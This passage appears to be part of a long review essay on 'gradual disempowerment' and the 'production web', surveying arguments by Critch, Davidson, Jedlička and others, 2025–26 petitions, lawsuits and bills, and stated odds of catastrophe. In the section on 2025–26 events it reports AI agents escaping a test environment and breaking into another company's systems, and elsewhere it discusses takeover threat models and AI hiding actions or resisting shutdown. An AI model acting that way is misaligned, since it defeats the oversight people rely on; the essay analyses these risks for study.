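because progress needs both flaws to fix and researchers loyal enough to fix them. Starting from 0.3, misalignment falls to about 0.22 in a year and eventually almost disappears. Now suppose that AI also takes on harder jobs each year, whose results people find more difficult to judge, and that this adds 0.064. Misalignment then settles at 0.2, where the gain and the loss cancel out. If it starts above 0.8, it rises until the AI is completely misaligned. So Davidson is right that research pushes AI away from the middle, but new abilities can hold it there for as long as they keep introducing new flaws.

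Research also doesn't help if nobody uses the results. One author expected a large alignment tax, so that safe systems would exist but competition would keep firms from adopting them. Faster research wouldn't fix this coordination failure unless it also lowered that tax.

### Whether to wait

Davidson concluded that people could postpone most work on gradual disempowerment. By the time a takeover or an AI-assisted coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful people or machines will resist any attempt. But people can study a gradual process as it unfolds, with much better AI to help. If everyone were losing out, everyone would also have a strong incentive to stop it.

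A commenter on another post about the paper supported this by imagining a few people in 1990 who foresaw the fake news and democratic decline of 2020 and had $100 million a year to prevent them. The commenter thought it wasn't obvious that their early start would have achieved much, since far more people failed to solve these problems after they had appeared, but wasn't sure the argument was right.

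The case against waiting is that people may lose the power to respond while they are still learning what is wrong. If a remedy needs at least half the influence people have today, and that influence shrinks by 5% a year, they have a little over 13 years to act. Taking five years to agree that there is a problem and ten more to pass and enforce a law would be too slow.

Duvenaud also thinks people will probably lose influence gradually until machines do much of the military's work or citizens have little connection with the state, and that something more like a coup will probably follow. If he is right, the gradual stage removes the defences against the sudden one, so the two problems can't be tackled one after the other.

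Davidson's advice is reasonable for research on how a largely automated society would work, because nobody has seen one and better evidence is coming. It is much less reasonable for safeguards that people have to bargain for, such as shares in AI companies or a legal right to a loyal AI adviser, because these are easier to get while employers and governments still need the people asking for them.

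### A public that fights back

Most of this debate is about leaders and their advisers, and the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that it leaves out the public. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examined the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit's group and found that every feedback in them makes matters worse. In his view, people are onlookers in these scenarios while technology pushes society towards catastrophe. But in past periods of rapid technological change, people have organised, rioted, changed laws and sometimes started revolutions.

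This criticism isn't quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who explain why they expect the economy, culture and the state to stop correcting one another. Jedlička himself notes that they expect automated security forces to contain a revolution. But they say little about how people might resist before those forces exist, when resistance has the best chance.

He names several mechanisms that could change the course of events, including how people interpret what is happening. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, whatever the state of its accounts. People will likewise respond to what they believe about AI, so who they blame for a round of redundancies may matter more politically than whether AI caused it.

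People who share an interpretation can organise around it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or fortunes depend on the industry, opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy. Personal attachments could strengthen both groups. He cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Some people who grow up with such companions might defend them, while others might resent machines that watch and restrict them, since people often try to regain a freedom when it is threatened.

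The European Union has stronger worker protection and stricter AI laws than the United States, while China's Communist Party can control both the industry and public discussion of it. Because of such differences, Jedlička thinks disempowerment is unlikely to be "global and permanent", which is how Kulveit and colleagues describe it. His objection is strong if countries that adopt AI slowly can survive alongside those that adopt it quickly. Otherwise, competition between states could eventually remove these differences.

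### The social singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so quickly that nobody can predict what follows. Jedlička argues that the great social upheaval writers usually expect during or after it could come first. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, when people begin to act as if its arrival were under way or inevitable. Their response must go beyond protest or slow regulation and be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI.

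An otherwise correct prediction of a singularity could defeat itself by frightening the public into stopping the technology. This would be the reverse of a bank run, in which a false belief comes true because people act on it. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings and the singularity might follow anyway.

He doesn't predict when such a break would come, and there is a good reason why nobody can. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One would start a riot alone, another would join if one person was already rioting, another if two were, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion instead needs two, the riot stops with the first rioter. A survey of the two crowds would find almost the same opinions. Public opinion about AI might similarly look much the same in the year before an upheaval as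 in a year when nothing happens.

### Whether conflict would restore people's influence

Jedlička's examples of resistance had different results. The Luddites broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made this punishable by death, soldiers suppressed the movement and the machines spread. Farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of the early 1830s did better. The courts transported hundreds of the rioters to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not come back on the old scale. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI.

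The screenwriters won largely because studios couldn't make new programmes without them. Jedlička suggests that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier machine-breakers did. But strikers rely on withholding work that others need, so strikes lose force as AI gets better at doing that work, and a protest that could succeed in 2027 could fail in 2040.

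Conflict can also lead to further disempowerment. Duvenaud fears that if most people lived on state payments, politics would become a constant fight over who gets how much, with many citizens as full-time activists. A government under that pressure would have a reason to take away citizens' influence. A ruler who had barely survived an uprising would have a strong motive to replace soldiers who might refuse orders next time. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could delay change for decades or fix a society's course permanently, and that a successful one could provoke a counter-revolution.

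So he makes a good case that the path will be rougher than Kulveit's group suggests, but a much weaker one that the outcome will be different. He says he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a method for building scenarios, and without one it is hard to tell which outcome resistance makes more likely.

### What people did in 2025 and 2026

People had started to notice before 2026. In 2025, a statement against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for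 safety slowdown* (2026) described as a consensus among the people building AI.

In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted to prepare for later coordination and did not call for an immediate slowdown. The letter is strong evidence that insiders had noticed a danger, but only weak evidence that they could act on it.

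It may still make action easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create common knowledge, where everyone knows that everyone else knows. Common knowledge helps the people in Granovetter's crowd who will act only if many others do. AI company employees also have leverage. In 2018 thousands of Google's employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company chose not to renew it. That leverage may not last, since AI now writes most of the code at some of these companies.

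A few interventions changed what companies were doing. OpenAI paused parts of its development of leading models after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. These cases count against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible or that governments always move too slowly. But the pauses were partial or short, and the government relied on export controls, which protect national security and give citizens no new say in such decisions.

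By Jedlička's standard, this isn't yet a social singularity. The employees were responding to something they expected, as his definition requires, but they didn't redirect the industry. OpenAI changed course, but only after something had gone wrong.

People can also act through the courts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Other families and users sued that November, and some of their suits allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. These suits show that families and users can notice harm in private conversations, where cultural influence is hardest to see, though sometimes only after a death. But a lawsuit needs an injury and a defendant, so there may be nobody to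 sue if a thousand companies each make people slightly less influential.

Congress had noticed too, but it had not legislated. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. It would require developers of the most advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model. Even after a bill passes, its measures can take time to start. With an 18-month delay, a bill that became law on 1 January 2027 would take effect in July 2028.

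A legislature can be slow even when people haven't lost control, because democracies deliberately make it hard for a majority to shut down a company, and did so long before AI. A better sign of lost influence would be a law that passed with broad support but that officials then found they couldn't enforce without unacceptable losses. Nothing in 2026 tested whether officials could enforce such a law.

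Nearly all of this activity concerned dangers that are fast or easy to name. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) based its call for a slowdown on the dangers of losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Slower development would also give people more time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but it wouldn't stop firms and ministries from handing more work to the models they already have. Mowshowitz has argued that restraining this use would be much harder than restraining development. Only a handful of companies develop the leading models, while millions of organisations decide whether to use them, and each has a rival that might use them if it doesn't.

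## How the two essays were received

By 2026, writers on AI risk had been discussing gradual loss of control for years, mainly on LessWrong and its sister site for researchers, the Alignment Forum, but most of the public alarm about AI that year concerned machines that turn on people.

### The 2021 essay and its readers

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* was popular on both sites. By May 2024, Critch's forum profile showed that it had 64 comments and 271 points from readers' votes. LessWrong users also vote each year on which older posts have proved valuable. When 238 people voted on posts from 2021, Critch's essay came 20th of 149 and Christiano's rival story came 18th, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to Critch's essay, the latest from June 2026.

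One reviewer had told everyone they mentored on alignment to study it. In *AI alignment reading group*, Alex Turner announced a Friday discussion of it for a group at Oregon State University.

Critch complained in the essay that the researchers who thought in technical terms about existential risk were almost never the ones who studied group behaviour among AI systems. He hoped to reach both groups and bring them together, but the responses came overwhelmingly from the existential risk researchers.

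Critch's essay on the production web remained a minority view. In November 2022, members of the safety team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reviewed ten accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *Threat Model Literature Review* describes Critch's account as plausible because society already has similar problems with fossil fuel companies. The only weakness it lists is commenters' objection that aligning each system with its user would remove the existential risk. The team filed the story under "specification gaming", in which a system meets the letter of its goal but not the intention. This classification matches Christiano's view that the production web is a failure of alignment. In the companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the team's consensus account is misaligned AI that seeks power. The team was choosing alignment projects, though, so its consensus is weak evidence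 of how likely it thought Critch's scenario was.

### A classification by who is responsible

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retold the production web in an academic paper. Stuart Russell is the co-author of a standard textbook on AI. The paper sorts large-scale harms from AI by asking who is accountable for them, and the questions come in a fixed order:

| Question | If the answer is no |
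|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization (if yes, Type 6: state weaponization) |

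The production web belongs to Type 1. The other five types refer to what the creators intended, and an economy that thousands of firms built separately has no single creator.

Critch and Russell also changed the companies' goals. In the 2021 version, the companies loosely aimed to maximize production, which led readers to ask why anyone would want so much steel. In the 2023 version, they pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, learned by imitating human business leaders. This is easier to believe, since some executives chase size for its own sake, but it also makes the companies look more like badly trained AI.

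The ending is also less certain. People have to decide when to shut the companies down by force. At best they succeed but suffer decades of economic disruption, possibly with famine. At worst there is a war, or everyone dies before mounting a defence. The paper recommends a regulator for algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which protects people from harms too slow for any one person to notice, such as traces of lead in food.

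*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines existing classifications, includes TASRA among the frameworks found through a systematic search. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists both TASRA and gradual disempowerment as related work, but Critch co-wrote that paper, so it isn't an independent citation.

### Critch turns to health care

In October 2024 Critch set out a practical conclusion in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He expected that an economy that no longer needed people would destroy them through pollution, resource depletion or war, a process he called industrial dehumanization. His remedy was to strengthen industries that exist to care for human bodies. A hospital company has no business without living patients, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep them alive. Critch was working at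 a company that gathers patients' medical records, researches their health questions and helps them prepare for appointments.

A commenter asked how people could keep their influence over the law once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that they would have to keep some power to survive. That answer makes health care one more place to defend human influence while people still have it, and the industry's customers would still need a source of money. A later reviewer had never believed the theory and doubted that the post had persuaded anyone to act on it. The 2021 essay's description of the problem was more influential than this post's solution.

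### The 2025 paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* also began on the forums, where Davidson, Greenblatt and others disputed it at length. The authors' post on the Effective Altruism Forum drew less attention, with 45 points and four comments.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the arguments in "Gradual Disempowerment" were even stronger than its authors claimed. He divided the danger into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent its worst misuse. In Phase 2, they have to stay in control of AI that is better than they are at nearly everything. He treated disempowerment as the default outcome for any world that gets through Phase 1. He also spelled out a premise he thought the authors had left implicit, that owners will increasingly let AI act without supervision because those who insist on supervising it will lose to those who don't.

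The two phases show why solving alignment might not be enough. But they also suggest that Phase 2 starts only after alignment is solved, which the paper doesn't say. Firms can stop hiring beginners, and feeds can fill with machine-made video, while alignment is unsolved.

According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen replied respectfully but assumed that humans would control the AI systems because they owned them, and that any threat would have to come from AI systems coordinating.

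*Gradual Disempowerment* reached a different audience in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. ICML accepts position papers, which argue for a view and need not report experiments, and it marks them in the title. The proceedings version is therefore called "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment". Acceptance means that reviewers thought machine-learning researchers should discuss the argument, not that the reviewers agreed with it.

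Two of the authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, then looked for evidence with researchers at Anthropic in *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, but it measured risks to individual users rather than humanity's influence over its institutions.

In 2026 other researchers applied the idea of gradual disempowerment to taxes on AI, budgets for prevention, culture and formulas for human power, while Petr Jedlička criticised it for leaving out the public. Fewer academic papers had tried to extend or correct the production web.

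### Companies and official reports

Neither text has changed how the leading organisations define their main task. In an April 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind named four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They then concentrated on misuse and misalignment. They didn't lack expertise in structural risk, since the contributors included Allan Dafoe, who had introduced the idea with Remco Zwetsloot in 2019. But a laboratory can't redesign the economy its models enter by training them differently.

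The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, distinguished "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions and stop overseeing them. The passive kind resembles gradual disempowerment, but "Gradual Disempowerment" had only just appeared and can't have been the source. The 2026 edition's definition of loss of control fits the idea less well.

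According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 edition found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios explained that AI would first have to get much better at skills such as long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Those skills matter for a rogue system, but a ministry can come to depend on a model that neither hides its actions nor resists shutdown.

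### Press coverage

The Decoder's *Study warns* accurately summarised the 2025 paper for readers who follow AI but quoted no critics. National coverage began on 19 October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose full headline adds that the scenario "may be the hardest to stop". One researcher called the scenario "a civilization-scale problem".

The paper was almost 21 months old by then, so its publication can't explain the timing of the CBS article. A few weeks earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in a widely read post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. This gave editors a reason to look for other ways AI might end badly. The CBS reporter, Shaun Raviv, also held a fellowship from the Tarbell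 Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for coverage of AI. The article therefore shows that the idea had reached a national newsroom, but not that the newsroom had much demand for it.

### The odds people have stated

The estimates that frightened people in September were mostly of the risk of catastrophe from AI in general. A few people have given odds that relate more directly to a gradual loss of control.

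Duvenaud's estimates appear in Rob Wiblin's summary of their August 2025 interview. Another of the paper's authors gave a rougher estimate in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an essay that also calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Davidson's estimate comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

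| Who | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | 50%, on top of 35% for losing control of an early AGI | Everyone dies by 2050 after people gradually cede control to AI |
| A forum commenter | About 40% | Something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power |
| Davidson, 2025 | Ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI | Everyone loses power although alignment is solved |
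| Duvenaud, 2025 | 70–80% | The destruction of much of what humanity values by 2100 |
| Another author of the paper, 2026 | "More likely than not" | Complete disempowerment and extinction, fast or gradual |

These estimates can't be ranked from most to least worried because they are about different events. Critch's 50% covers only extinction by 2050, so someone who expected people to live on comfortably without influence could reject it and still accept the commenter's 40%. Duvenaud's definition of doom would include an ordinary takeover, and his estimate runs to 2100.

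The conditions differ as well. Critch's 50% is a share of all possible futures, including the 35% in which an early AGI has already sealed humanity's fate. Among the remaining 65%, the chance of the slow extinction is

50 ÷ 65 ≈ 77%.

He was therefore much more pessimistic about a world that survives its first AGI than the 50% suggests.

The commenter and Davidson may not disagree, because the commenter's 40% covered both disempowerment and extreme power concentration, which Davidson separated. If power concentration were ten times as likely as everyone losing power, the 40% would divide into about 36% for the first and under 4% for the second.

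In an August 2020 survey, 75 AI safety and governance researchers judged how likely each of five scenarios was, assuming that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. The survey came too early to include the production web. The nearest option was the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which machines pursue goals that are easy to measure. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. For a researcher who put the chance of any such catastrophe at 10%, a 12.5% answer implies an overall probability of 1.25%. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario got an estimate of 70% or more from at least one person.

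None of these estimates comes from a calculation that another person could check. Critch's post also wrongly gives 80% of his 50% as 44% instead of 40%. His figures are most useful for tracking how his own opinion changed. In 2021 he put the chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would cause extinction this century at 10% or more. Three years later he put the chance of slow extinction by 2050 at 50%. The events aren't identical and the earlier figure was a minimum, but he had probably become more worried.

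### Why the second text travelled further

Timing is the obvious explanation for the difference, though any explanation is partly guesswork. Critch published 20 months before ChatGPT, when software that could run a company's office work was hard to picture. By January 2025 many readers had seen AI write code, essays and legal drafts, so they could imagine the scenario by starting from their own jobs.

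The form of the two essays probably affected their reception too. The 2021 essay told several versions of a story and used an awkward acronym, while the 2025 paper made numbered claims and had a name that people could understand without reading the paper. Its six authors could also present the argument to more audiences than one author could. Mowshowitz had been making a similar case for some time with little success and hoped a formal paper would be more credible.

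TASRA complicates this explanation. It was an academic paper with an unusually well-known co-author, published seven months after ChatGPT and only weeks after leading scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk, yet it didn't make the production web famous. It presented that story as one example under one of six types of risk, so readers could remember the classification and forget the companies in the story. The 2025 paper had a single idea, which may have mattered more than the academic format.

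The subject matter may have helped as well. Losing a first job to software, or preferring a chatbot's company to a friend's, is much closer to most people's experience than factories that use up the oxygen. Sociologists, tax lawyers and journalists can write about these changes without first having to believe that AI could cause human extinction.
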